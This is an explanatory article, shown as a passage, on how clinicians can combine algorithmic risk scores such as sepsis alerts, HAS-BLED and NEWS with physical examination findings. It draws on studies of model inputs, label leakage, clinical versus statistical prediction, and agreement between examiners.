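# Combining algorithmic risk scores with clinical examination in high-stakes medical decisions

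## Risk scores, physical examination and the problem of combining them

Doctors and nurses deciding whether to treat, admit or monitor a patient often have two kinds of evidence: a risk score and examination findings. A risk score is a number that a rule or model computes from recorded data to estimate how likely a patient is to have an outcome such as sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection), serious bleeding or death. Examination findings are what a clinician observes by looking at, listening to, touching or questioning the patient. The two kinds of evidence overlap, and they occasionally contradict each other.

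Scores of this kind are now common in American hospitals. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed a national survey in which 71% of hospitals reported having predictive AI integrated with the electronic health record, up from 66% a year earlier. Hospitals most often used it to predict inpatients' risks or the course of their illness. Adoption was 86% among hospitals in multi-hospital systems and 37% among independent ones. The definition of predictive AI included traditional statistics as well as machine learning.

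### A sepsis flag in Henderson, Nevada

Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, has described a case in which a risk score conflicted with a physical examination. In the version in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, Hart was helping in the emergency department and listening to the ambulance report on an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure when the hospital's electronic system flagged her for sepsis. The charge nurse told Hart to put her in a room at once, take her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart examined her and saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, so a large volume of fluid could end up in her lungs. Hart objected. The charge nurse repeated the instruction, citing the alert, and Hart refused. A physician who overheard the argument instead ordered dopamine, which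 raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

This is the nurse's account. A hospital spokesperson would not comment on a specific case, and described AI as "one of the many tools that supports, not supersedes" the judgment of staff. An earlier Associated Press report, *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* (Perrone, 2025), describes the treatment differently. In that version, the patient received a slow infusion of fluids after the physician stepped in, and the report does not mention dopamine. Neither article gives a final diagnosis. The AI Incident Database, a public register of harms involving AI, lists the developer of the alert as unknown. Fierce Healthcare's *Dignity Health fights sepsis with natural language processing, targeted alerts* describes sepsis software that Dignity Health, the hospital's parent chain, built to run on top of the health record,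 but nothing links that product to this alert.

So the score may well have been right, and the case cannot show otherwise. A dialysis catheter is a possible route for infection, so seeing one gives no reason to think sepsis less likely. But it did raise the likely harm from the standard treatment. The protocol turned the flagged probability of sepsis into an order for fluids, and Hart's finding was relevant to that order.

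### What a risk score is

The simplest scores need only a pencil. HAS-BLED estimates the risk of major bleeding in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that doctors commonly treat with blood thinners. It gives one point for each of nine items. Under the definitions in *Antithrombotic Management and Long-Term Outcomes of Patients with Atrial Fibrillation*, these are:

- uncontrolled high blood pressure (systolic above 160)
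- abnormal kidney function (dialysis, a transplant or high creatinine)
- abnormal liver function
- a previous stroke
- a history of bleeding or a predisposition to it
- unstable clotting tests on warfarin-type drugs
- age over 65
- antiplatelet or anti-inflammatory drugs
- eight or more alcoholic drinks a week

Three points or more count as high risk.

Researchers turn a total score into a risk estimate by following patients with each total and counting the bleeds. The *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias*, from Japan, gives these rates of major bleeding per 100 patient-years (for example, 100 patients followed for a year): 1.13 at zero points, 1.02 at one, 1.88 at two, 3.74 at three, 8.70 at four and 12.50 at five. The rate should rise with the score, so the slightly lower rate at one point than at zero is probably noise.

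HAS-BLED already counts dialysis, the fact at issue in Henderson, as one point out of nine. That weight is a choice, and another bleeding score, ATRIA, gives severe kidney disease three points out of ten, according to the review *Research progress on bleeding risk assessment models in anticoagulant therapy*.

A machine-learning model replaces hand-set points with weights that a computer fits to past patients' records, and it usually uses many more inputs. COMPOSER, a sepsis model at the University of California San Diego, uses laboratory results, vital signs, other illnesses, medications and demographics. A score that a hospital regularly recalculates for its inpatients, to prompt staff to check on them or escalate care, is usually called an early warning score.

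Language models can add information from written notes to a risk score. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of COMPOSER that still fires an alarm on its score alone when the score is above 0.75. Between 0.5 and 0.75, where the model is least certain, a language model searches the patient's notes for signs and symptoms of sepsis and of conditions that resemble it. A separate calculator turns those signs into a likelihood for each diagnosis. In this range, the alarm goes off only if severe sepsis ranks among the top five diagnoses and the notes suggest a bacterial infection. The language model was Mixtral 8x7B, which is now old. Generative AI is already common in hospital records, with 31.5% of US hospitals reporting it in 2024, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US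 hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*, though that figure covers generative AI in general rather than risk prediction specifically.

### What the examination yields

A model works on what a person or device has entered, whether it adds up nine points or processes every note in the file. Unrecorded information is what the clinician knows about the patient that the model does not receive as input. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy researcher at Berkeley, gave Scientific American two examples: how patients answer questions and how they walk. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in California, described patients who look unwell even though their laboratory results and monitor readings show nothing wrong. Gestalt is the overall view a clinician forms, from all of this information and without a formal rule, of how ill the patient is.

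UC Davis Health piloted a chest sensor that tracked heart rate, temperature and breathing, and told nurses that it could help detect bleeding in the brain early. Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse there, objected that those readings change late in a stroke. The earlier signs are difficulty rousing the patient, slurred speech and loss of balance, none of which the sensor measured. UC Davis did not adopt the device because it saw no clear advantage in the alerts over existing monitors.

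Testimony like this is limited evidence, because Beebe is a union representative and people remember the times their instinct was right. It establishes that clinicians notice things no model receives as input, but how much those things improve a prediction has to be measured.

Whether information counts as unrecorded also depends on which data the model uses and when it runs. COMPOSER alone cannot use a doctor's note that the patient is confused, but the version with the language model can. A finding that a nurse types in an hour after the score ran was unrecorded when the score was calculated. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the Henderson patient's catheter was already in her file from an earlier visit or whether the system had no record of her before that day.

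### How to tell whether a score is any good

An invented group of 100 patients is enough to show the basic measures. Ten of them have sepsis, and the score flags 26.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 72 | 74 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the score flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag, here 72 of 90, also 80%. The flag is therefore four times as common in patients with sepsis as in the others, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 4. A nurse answering an alert will care more about the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have sepsis. That is 8 of 26, or 31%, and it drops when the disease is rarer. If only 2 patients in 100 had sepsis, with sensitivity and specificity unchanged,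 fewer than 8 in 100 alerts would be correct.

The same arithmetic applies to real sepsis scores. On past emergency visits, Shashikumar and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 72.9% for COMPOSER alone and a positive predictive value of 22.6%, so more than three in four alerts were false. Adding the language model barely changed sensitivity, at 72.1%, but raised the positive predictive value to 52.9%. Results were similar on 754 later visits, when the system ran live in two emergency departments. Using the notes without COMPOSER, the language model detected only 34.4% of cases.

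Whether an alarm counts as false also depends on the definition used. Two of the researchers, both clinicians, reviewed 50 of the false alarms and agreed that 31 of those patients had a suspected bacterial infection when the alarm fired, so a doctor might have found those alarms useful. Mitchell complains that roughly half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false positives, but compared with these figures, that would be a good result for a sepsis alert.

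All of these numbers change when a hospital moves the alarm threshold. Discrimination, which is how well a score ranks patients over its whole range, does not depend on the threshold. It is usually measured by the AUC (area under the curve), or c-statistic, which is the chance that a random patient with the outcome scores higher than a random patient without it. The 10 patients with sepsis and the 90 without make 900 possible pairs. If the patient with sepsis has the higher score in 720 of them, the AUC is 0.80. Ranking patients at random would give 0.5. The *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias* reports AUCs of only 0.6 to 0.7 for the newer bleeding scores that were meant to improve on HAS-BLED, which leaves considerable room for other evidence to improve the predictions.

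Calibration is agreement between predicted and observed risk. Of the patients to whom a score gives 20%, about 20% should have the outcome. A score can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. If every probability from a well-calibrated model were halved, the ranking and the AUC would be unchanged, but a patient whose true risk is 20% would be given 10%. That may not matter much for deciding whom to see first, but it matters a great deal for comparing the probability with a treatment threshold (the probability of disease above which treating is expected to do more good than harm) or adjusting it for a bedside finding.

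### The dispute over clinical and statistical prediction

Psychologists were arguing over whether an expert or a formula makes the better forecast long before hospitals had electronic records. The argument took its modern shape in 1954 with *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a book by Paul Meehl of the University of Minnesota. Meehl asked a narrow question: given a set of facts about a person, is it better to predict what will happen by weighing those facts in the head or by putting them through an equation or table?

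Meehl found 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strict the criteria were, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the clinician or better. The extracts in Pollock, *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, show that the book was guarded. Nearly all the studies tested predictions of one of three outcomes: success in training, return to crime, or recovery from a major psychosis. Meehl called the clinician in them "a shadowy figure" because few of them reported how individual judges had done. He declined to generalise as strongly as some colleagues had.

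One of the studies, by Theodore Sarbin, bears directly on the value of meeting the person. It compared two forecasts of first-term grades for 162 university students. A clerk made one by putting each student's school rank and aptitude score into an equation. Counsellors made the other after interviewing the student. They had the same two numbers, along with further tests, a personality inventory, another interviewer's notes and an eight-page form. For women, the forecasts were about equally accurate, correlating with actual grades at 0.69 for the counsellors and 0.70 for the equation. For men, the correlations were 0.35 for the counsellors and 0.45 for the equation. Meehl treated the overall difference as insignificant, but later counted the gap for men as real. On either reading, the counsellors did no better than the equation, despite the interview and the extra information.

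In 1989 Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl took the argument to a general scientific readership with an article in *Science*, *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment*. The fullest count came in 2000, when Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled the studies of human health and behaviour and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, had already set out the tally for the same 136 studies. They called a result a win only if the gap was about as large as that between 50% and 60% correct:

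| Result | Studies |
|---|---|
| Formula clearly better | 64 |
| About equal | 64 |
| Clinician clearly better | 8 |

The totals vary with how the studies are analysed. Across the analyses in the 2000 paper, the formula clearly outperformed the clinician in 33% to 47% of studies and did clearly worse in 6% to 16%. Grove and Meehl hoped to identify a field in which experts excel, but found nothing that the eight studies favouring clinicians had in common. Training and experience also made little or no difference.

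The formula ties with human judgment as often as it beats it, so it matters how one interprets the ties. Grove and Meehl would favor the formula when the two tie because it is usually cheaper. That argument is persuasive for a university admissions office, but less so for an emergency department, where somebody will examine the patient anyway.

The way Grove and Meehl selected studies makes their result harder to apply at the bedside. They kept a study only if both sides had the same data or if one side's data contained all of the other's. In most of the studies the clinician had everything the formula had and more, so when the clinician did worse, the evidence for the formula was stronger. But they excluded studies in which each side had facts that the other lacked, and that is close to the situation in a modern hospital. The model has months of laboratory values that no nurse will read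 during an ambulance handover, and the nurse has seen the catheter, which the model has no data on. Nobody has time to read the whole file in practice, although one could argue that the case still fits the selection rule because the nurse could in principle read it.

### Observing and combining

These studies compared ways of combining data, not who should collect it, and several suggest that clinicians collect it rather well. In 1941 Wittman published a scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would fare after electroshock therapy. Staff rated 30 items, some of them highly interpretive, from the social history and the psychiatric examination. The items were weighted using judgement and earlier studies, and the weights were not fitted to the patients being assessed. The scale correctly classified 90% of the patients who went into remission, against 52% for the psychiatrists' own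 forecasts, and 85% of the unimproved patients, against 49%. Combining the ratings by rule made them far more useful, even though some were as impressionistic as a clinician's remarks at the bedside.

In another study in Meehl's book, skilled readers of case files rated a handful of fairly complex factors from first interviews. A crude index built from their ratings correlated 0.52 with the eventual outcome in a fresh sample of 47 cases. When the same readers predicted the outcome directly from the same interviews, their predictions had no validity, and they did not agree with one another. Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded more generally in 1989 that a special ability to observe is different from a special ability to predict by combining observations.

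The psychologist Robert Holt, the main dissenter in this literature, objected that such contests test only the last step of clinical work and ignore the judgement involved in deciding what to look for. This criticism of the studies seems fair, but it is compatible with their result. We can accept that Hart was right to look below the collarbone and still doubt that anyone can estimate in their head the combined risk from a catheter and a sepsis score of 0.6. Meehl also allowed exceptions for rare, decisive facts that a formula does not contain, such as a broken leg.

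### Three ways to combine them

People can certainly learn from both statistics and experience, but when a formula and a clinician make different predictions about one patient, somebody has to decide how to act. Grove and Meehl therefore thought it evasive to respond, as many do, that sensible clinicians use both methods and so there is nothing to argue about. There are broadly three ways to resolve such a disagreement.

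The clinician can weigh the score mentally alongside everything else they know about the patient. Most hospitals work this way by default, and its great advantage is that any finding can count, including one that nobody foresaw. The drawback is that it leaves the combining to the clinician, who is worse at it than a formula. One of the studies Meehl reviewed gives an early hint of this problem. Counsellors who already knew a formula's forecast of a student's grades tended to do slightly worse than the formula alone, though the difference was of borderline significance. However, the counsellors who were poor forecasters caught up with the good ones once they could use the formula's table.

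A formula can combine the risk score with the examination finding. The clinician examines the patient and records the finding, and a fixed rule, rather than the clinician's judgment, then raises or lowers the risk by an amount estimated from data on earlier patients. This works only for findings whose effect on risk has been measured. The adjustment will be wrong if the score already reflects the finding, because the finding is then counted twice.

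The finding can also become an input to the score. A nurse ticks a box, or a doctor writes a note that a language model reads, and the model includes the observation when it computes the risk. Wittman's scale did this on paper in 1941, and HAS-BLED does it whenever someone enters a point for dialysis. One difficulty is timing. A field for dialysis in the Henderson protocol might have stopped the order for fluids, but only if someone had filled it in before the flag appeared, and the flag appeared while Hart was still listening to the ambulance report.

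## Checking what the score has and has not seen

A bedside finding should change how a clinician reads a risk score only to the extent that the score does not already reflect it. A sepsis score of 40 looks the same whether or not the model had any information about the patient's kidneys, and a clinician who guesses wrong will either count a kidney finding twice or ignore one that matters. Someone therefore has to check the model's inputs, preferably before the first alert.

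### Going through the inputs

For each input, the auditor writes down what it is, when it enters the record, who enters it and how the model handles a blank. The auditor then lists what a clinician would look for in a patient with the condition and notes which input, if any, captures each item. People tend to skip this second step, but a list of the model's inputs doesn't show what is missing from it. A hospital's data staff could do the audit once for each model, together with a nurse and a doctor who will receive the alerts, and repeat it when the model changes.

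The Epic Sepsis Model is a good score to practise on because so many hospitals use it. Epic Systems, an American company that sells health record software, released the first version in 2018 and a quite different second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that by August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, and more than 100 organisations still used the first.

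The second version gives each adult patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that this version uses 66 features, which Epic chose from 900 candidates. The groups of inputs below come from *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), by Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, who tested the model at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. The column on who records the inputs describes ordinary hospital practice.

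| Inputs | Who records them, and when | If blank | Related bedside sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vital signs and oxygen delivery | A nurse or a monitor, at each round of observations | Blank oxygen delivery counts as room air; other blanks stay blank | Work of breathing: the breathing rate may get in, but straining neck muscles or an inability to finish a sentence probably do not |
| Nursing assessments | A nurse, filling in set fields at scheduled checks | Stays blank | Confusion: gets in only if the nurse fills in a field that the model uses |
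| Laboratory values | The laboratory, after a clinician orders the test | Stays blank | Mottled skin: probably no direct input, though a high lactate can reflect the same poor circulation |
| Diagnoses and procedures | Clinicians and coders, often at an earlier visit | Stays blank | Dialysis catheter: kidney failure or past dialysis may be on file, but a catheter that someone has just noticed is not |
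| Medications given | A nurse, at the time of the dose | Stays blank | None: an antibiotic mostly shows that somebody already suspects infection |

The last column is partly guesswork, because the published studies list groups of inputs rather than all 66 features. Epic makes the details available to its customers, so a hospital can replace each "may" and "probably" with a yes or a no. The score also uses age and previous use of the hospital, which have no obvious counterpart at the bedside.

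The column on blanks usually gets too little attention. Suppose a patient has an oxygen saturation of 94% while receiving six litres of oxygen a minute. If nobody has entered the oxygen, the model scores the patient as if the reading were taken on room air, where 94% is close to normal. A nurse who can see the mask knows that the patient is sicker than the score suggests.

Other missing values affect the score in subtler ways. Models built from decision trees, like this one, usually learn from past patients how to handle a missing value. Most past patients without a lactate result had none because nobody was worried enough to order the test, so a missing result may lower the score. But a patient who arrived four minutes ago has no result only because there hasn't been time to get one.

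Epic recommends discarding scores from the first hour of a visit if there is no blood count yet, because they vary too much. Wong and colleagues followed this advice in four health systems and had to exclude the 9.8% to 30.1% of patients with sepsis who had already met the criteria in that first hour. For these patients, the examination and history were most of the available evidence. The Henderson flag appeared at about this stage of a visit.

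The audit should also establish what the output means. Dutta and colleagues warn that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. In the health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the threshold that caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37, so a doctor who moves between hospitals can't assume that the same score counts as high in both.

### Four ways to miss something

The simplest gap is a sign that nobody records. Mottled skin, a blotchy discolouration that often starts around the knees when the circulation is failing, is a likely example. Another is the sense of not feeling right about a patient, which Melissa Beebe, the UC Davis nurse, told Scientific American "could be just the way their skin looks or feels to me."

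BioButton, the chest sensor that UC Davis tried on Beebe's bone marrow transplant unit in 2023, had the same kind of gap. Staff could have exposed it in minutes by listing the device's measurements in one column and the early signs of a bleed in the brain in another, because none of the signs matched a measurement. Beebe had asked for a formal discussion with hospital leaders before the rollout. The pilot lasted about a year. According to Beebe, the hospital found that nurses spotted trouble in very sick patients much faster than the device did, though the hospital's own statement doesn't go that far.

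The information that goes unrecorded changes over time. Techkoll's *Köpenhamnsforskare har tränat AI som bedömer dödsrisk utifrån ett ansiktsfoto* (2026) reports that researchers at the University of Copenhagen have trained a model to estimate the risk of early death from a photograph of the patient's face at admission. The university says the model performs 34% better than the points system now used in emergency departments. That figure comes from a press release, and it's not clear what it measures, but the work suggests that some of what a nurse notices at a glance could become an input to a score.

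A clinician may also record a sign in a form the model cannot use. For example, COMPOSER cannot use the note about a confused patient without its language model. Dutta and colleagues suggest that future versions of Epic's model might improve by using such notes. Until then, a nurse can sometimes make the confusion available to the model by entering it in a field the model uses, if the audit has identified that field.

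Some signs also enter the record late or wrongly. A score calculated a few minutes ago may rely on a blood pressure from four hours ago, or on a breathing rate that somebody estimated without counting. The outcome a model learns to predict can also be late. Many sepsis models learn from Sepsis-3, a definition that combines suspected infection with signs of organ failure. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read vignettes based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the definition. A model can therefore warn of "sepsis" several hours before the patient meets the definition, but after a doctor would have started treatment.

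The hardest problem to spot arises when treatment has changed the outcome. The best-known example is in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), in which Rich Caruana and colleagues predicted who would die of pneumonia. Models trained on hospital records predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. Hospitals had usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the effective care they got there, rather than the asthma, brought their death rate below that of other patients.

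This prediction is reasonable for patients who will get the same intensive care, but it would be dangerous as a guide to who can go home, which is one of the things doctors wanted such a model for. A list of inputs would not reveal the error, because the input was present and correct. The auditor has to ask what hospitals usually did for past patients with this feature, and whether the score will influence that same decision.

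Existing alarms create a similar problem for new ones. Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues (2025), in *The early warning paradox*, use data from King's College Hospital in London to show that evaluations can give paradoxical results if they overlook the warning systems already in use. This could happen when an alarm brings a team that saves the patient. The record then shows dangerous vital signs followed by survival, and a new model trained on that record could underestimate how dangerous those signs are.

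### Models that learn from clinicians' orders

A score can also reflect the clinician's opinion more than anyone intended. Doctors mostly order a test for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, when they already suspect a heart attack. A model may therefore learn that a troponin order predicts a heart attack. That prediction would be accurate, but it would tell the doctor who ordered the test nothing new. Springer Nature Communities' *Behind the paper*, written by the researchers behind a large study of this effect, compares the effect to looking over the doctor's shoulder.

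*Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) describes models trained on 42.9 million hospital admissions without any test results or vital signs. The models used demographic details, information available at admission and first-day charges, which show what clinicians ordered and did. They predicted death in hospital with an AUC of 0.89, a prolonged stay with 0.82 and readmission within 30 days with 0.71. These figures were close to published results for models that used the full record, which had an average of 217,000 features per patient, compared with about 120 for these models. The two sets of models were tested on different patients, so the comparison is loose, but the similarity is hard to explain unless clinicians' actions carry much of the information.

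Denis Agniel, Isaac Kohane and Griffin Weber had found much the same for individual tests in *Biases in electronic health record data due to processes within the healthcare system* (2018). They looked at 272 laboratory tests in about 670,000 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of the tests, whether someone had ordered the test was associated with three-year survival, regardless of the result. They compared the timing of the order with the result for 174 tests, and the timing predicted survival better for 118 of them.

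Part of what a doctor sees can reach the model even if no one records the finding. A doctor who sees mottled skin may never write it down but may well order a lactate, and the order goes into the record within seconds. If the score then rises, the doctor may take the increase as independent support for the suspicion that prompted the order.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how far the first Epic model depended on clinicians already suspecting sepsis. They tested it on 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan from 2018 to 2020. Patients developed sepsis in 4.9% of these stays. They ran three tests, each using less of each stay than the one before. The last used only scores from before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, which was an order for fluids, antibiotics, a lactate test or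 a blood culture.

| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUC of 0.47 is slightly worse than ranking patients at random. Most evaluations had included scores up to the time the patient met the sepsis criteria, but in 84.8% of the stays with sepsis, clinicians had already ordered one of these tests or treatments by then.

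Some of the fall in performance probably occurs because an earlier cut-off leaves the model with fewer measurements and a patient who may not yet be very ill, which would make any predictor do worse. The fall still matters in practice, because an alert would be most useful before anyone suspects sepsis.

### The second Epic model

These results are for a model that Epic has since replaced, although many hospitals still use it. Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 encounters in four American health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version and from 0.82 to 0.92 for the second. When they counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate or a culture, the second version's AUC fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. At the University of Michigan, the second version's AUC was 0.80, compared with 0.47 for the first version in the earlier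 study. The two studies define sepsis differently, and the later one leaves fluids out of its list of orders, but differences in definition are unlikely to explain most of such a large gap.

So the second version does provide information that clinicians have not yet acted on. When it was right, its warning typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians' first order, depending on the health system.

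Wong and colleagues suspect that the first version did poorly partly because it used antibiotics as a predictor, and they write that the second version addressed such concerns. But Dutta and colleagues list medication administration among the second version's inputs, so it may still have some of the same problem, and a hospital should ask which drugs it uses.

Dutta and colleagues' results are mixed on how much the model depends on clinicians' suspicion of sepsis. In 198,494 encounters, the model had an AUC of 0.89 for Sepsis-3. The AUC did not fall when they cut off the data at the first blood culture or antibiotic order, but it fell to 0.75 when they cut off the data at the first lactate order. In their discussion, they report no significant loss of performance before clinicians recognise sepsis, which is hard to reconcile with that drop. But precision improved at the same cut-off, which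 suggests that the mix of patients also changed, so the drop may overstate the model's dependence on clinicians' suspicion.

Better inputs also cannot fix how cases are counted. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as a case only if someone took a culture and gave antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated therefore counts as a non-case, and an alert for that patient counts as false. The model was in use during Wong and colleagues' study, so its alerts may have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that made patients count as cases. They found no rise in the recorded rate of sepsis, which makes a large effect less likely.

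A score can predict sepsis well over a whole hospital stay but much less well at the moment a nurse reads it. Evaluations usually take the highest score in each stay and test how well it separates patients who developed sepsis from those who did not. Tuttle and colleagues found an AUC of 0.86 this way in 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston. When they checked the model hour by hour for whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC averaged 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one.

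Their hospitals used the model without training it on local patients, which probably made it less accurate. Locally trained versions did better when researchers evaluated each score separately, with an AUC of 0.84 over eight hours in Dutta and colleagues' study and 0.75 to 0.86 over four hours in Wong and colleagues'. But false alarms were a problem everywhere. At the threshold that caught 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients in Wong and colleagues' study had sepsis.

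Researchers also disagree about what to do with the surplus alerts. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeats for a period such as eight hours. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this, the AUC fell to 0.53, apparently because an early false alarm suppressed a later, more useful one. A nurse who hasn't had an alert for several hours should therefore check whether the score is low or the alarm is muted.

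### How much a fuller record adds

If scores miss things, an obvious remedy is to give them more data. A very large Danish study, published in The Lancet Digital Health in 2026, tested this by comparing two ways of predicting death within 24 hours. The first was the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which adds up points for breathing rate, oxygen saturation, use of extra oxygen, blood pressure, pulse, consciousness and temperature. The second was a machine-learning model that also used demographics, laboratory results and a computer-generated summary of the patient's medical history.

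Yesil's (2026) summary, *AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients*, describes data from 2,080,765 encounters at 15 hospitals from 2018 to 2023. The preprint, *Complex models, marginal benefits*, used a slightly larger set of admissions and reported an AUC of 0.932 for the machine-learning model and 0.902 for NEWS. The researchers also weighted the patients statistically to reduce the distortion that treatment causes.

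The researchers calculated net benefit to see whether the difference would matter on a ward. This measure credits a score for each death it correctly flags and subtracts a penalty for false alarms. The penalty is smaller when a hospital is willing to act at a low risk. In the published figures Yesil gives, the machine-learning model correctly identified at most 1.9 more deaths per 10,000 patients overall than NEWS. The gain was 0.9 per 10,000 among patients with a NEWS of 0 to 4, and 78.1 per 10,000, or roughly one extra death for every 130 patients, among those with 7 or more.

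The researchers also tested NEWS without blood pressure and temperature. It made only 0.1 fewer correct identifications per 10,000 low-risk patients, but 60.2 fewer per 10,000 high-risk patients. The preprint estimates that skipping these two measurements would free the equivalent of 98 full-time staff a year. However, a hospital needs the full NEWS, including both measurements, to know that a patient is low-risk.

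The study does not show that a nurse's impression would add little to the score, even though laboratory results and years of medical history added so little. It compared one set of recorded data with a larger set, and the additions did not include mottled skin. Deaths within 24 hours are also rare in low-risk patients, so even a perfect predictor would have few to find, and any new source of information would look almost useless by this measure. NEWS is already partly a bedside examination, since someone has to judge whether the patient is alert or confused.

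The study also does not support the opposite conclusion, that the remaining errors must come from things only a clinician can see. Some deaths may be unpredictable for everyone. The study suggests looking for the value of a bedside examination among patients who are already unwell, because extra information of any kind had room to help in that group.

Complex models have done better in other comparisons. Inside Precision Medicine reported on a test of six scores in nearly 363,000 American ward encounters. The machine-learning score, eCART, reached an AUC of 0.895, against 0.829 for NEWS. Two other proprietary scores, the Rothman Index and Epic's Deterioration Index, did no better than NEWS, at 0.828 and 0.808. The outcome was death or transfer to intensive care, which is more common than death alone and depends partly on clinicians' decisions.

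When clinicians are the predictors, it matters whether their decisions also affect the outcome. In *Assessing Risk of Early ICU Admission or Death at Emergency Department Triage*, clinical judgement predicted admission to intensive care within 24 hours better than every early warning score, but it predicted death within 24 hours worse than all the scores but one. Clinicians may well have noticed things that the scores didn't include. But a clinician who thinks a patient looks terrible can also help to get that patient into intensive care, and so make the prediction come true.

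### Language models on written cases

Language models now outperform doctors on many written diagnostic cases. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft turned 304 cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into step-by-step exercises. Each began with a short summary, and the diagnostician had to ask for any further history, examination findings or test results. Microsoft's system, running OpenAI's o3 model, diagnosed 80% of cases correctly, and 85.5% in its most accurate configuration. Experienced physicians averaged 20%, though they were generalists working on unusually hard cases without their usual reference sources.

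The model had a smaller but still clear advantage over physicians in real emergency visits. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, Peter Brodeur and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 model and two attending physicians the same written information about patients at a Boston hospital. Using only what was available at triage, the model named the correct diagnosis or something very close to it in about two thirds of cases, and the physicians did so in roughly half. o1 is now old, and current models would probably do better.

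The input audit applies here too, and the person who recorded the information had nearly always examined the patient. In the emergency cases, staff had taken the vital signs and typed a few sentences about why the patient had come. In the Microsoft exercise, the system had to decide which examination to request, a part of clinical skill that earlier tests left out. But another language model supplied the finding, either by looking it up in the published case or, if the case did not mention it, by making up a plausible one. Where the finding was real, a doctor had already felt the abdomen or listened to the chest, and whoever wrote up the case knew the diagnosis when deciding what to include.

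These results are strong evidence that a language model can combine findings well. But they provide little evidence about how it would do with an incomplete or mistaken examination, such as one in which nobody had looked below the patient's collarbone.

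## Examining the patient before looking at the score

Once a hospital knows which signs a score leaves out, someone has to examine the patient for them. Their findings are useful only if another competent examiner would report much the same thing. The findings are also less useful if the examiner already knew the score, because people tend to find what they expect.

### How well examiners agree

Suppose two nurses separately examine the same 100 patients for mottled skin, and each sees it in 20 of them.

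| | Nurse B: mottled | Nurse B: not mottled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse A: mottled | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Nurse A: not mottled | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The nurses agree on 84 patients, but they would often agree even if they were guessing. If each picked 20 patients at random, both would say "mottled" for about 4 patients and "not mottled" for about 64, which makes 68 agreements. Kappa is the examiners' improvement over chance divided by the largest improvement possible, which here is (84 − 68) / (100 − 68), or 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

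A value of 0.4 to 0.6 counts as moderate agreement, and 0.6 to 0.8 as substantial, on the scale in teaching slides from University Hospitals, an American hospital group. These labels are conventions, and "moderate" may be generous here, since the two nurses disagreed about 8 of the 20 patients whom at least one of them called mottled.

Raw agreement is most misleading when a finding is rare. UCSF's *Reliability and measurement error*, a teaching text, gives an example in which two radiologists each call 5 of 200 x-rays abnormal but never pick the same one. They agree on 95% of the x-rays, yet their kappa is slightly below zero.

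Published kappas vary a lot, even for a single sign. The knee values below come from the review *Clinical assessment of effusion in knee osteoarthritis*, and the lung values from *Validity of Lung Ultrasound*, which compared ultrasound with listening to the chest.

| Finding | Kappa between examiners |
|---|---|
| Fluid in the knee, by tapping the kneecap | 0.75, 0.19 and −0.02 in three studies |
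| Fluid in the knee, by pushing it across the joint (bulge sign) | 0.14 and −0.04 in two studies |
| Normal breath sounds | 0.30 in one study, 0.41 to 0.46 in others |
| Normal lung pattern on ultrasound | 0.90 |
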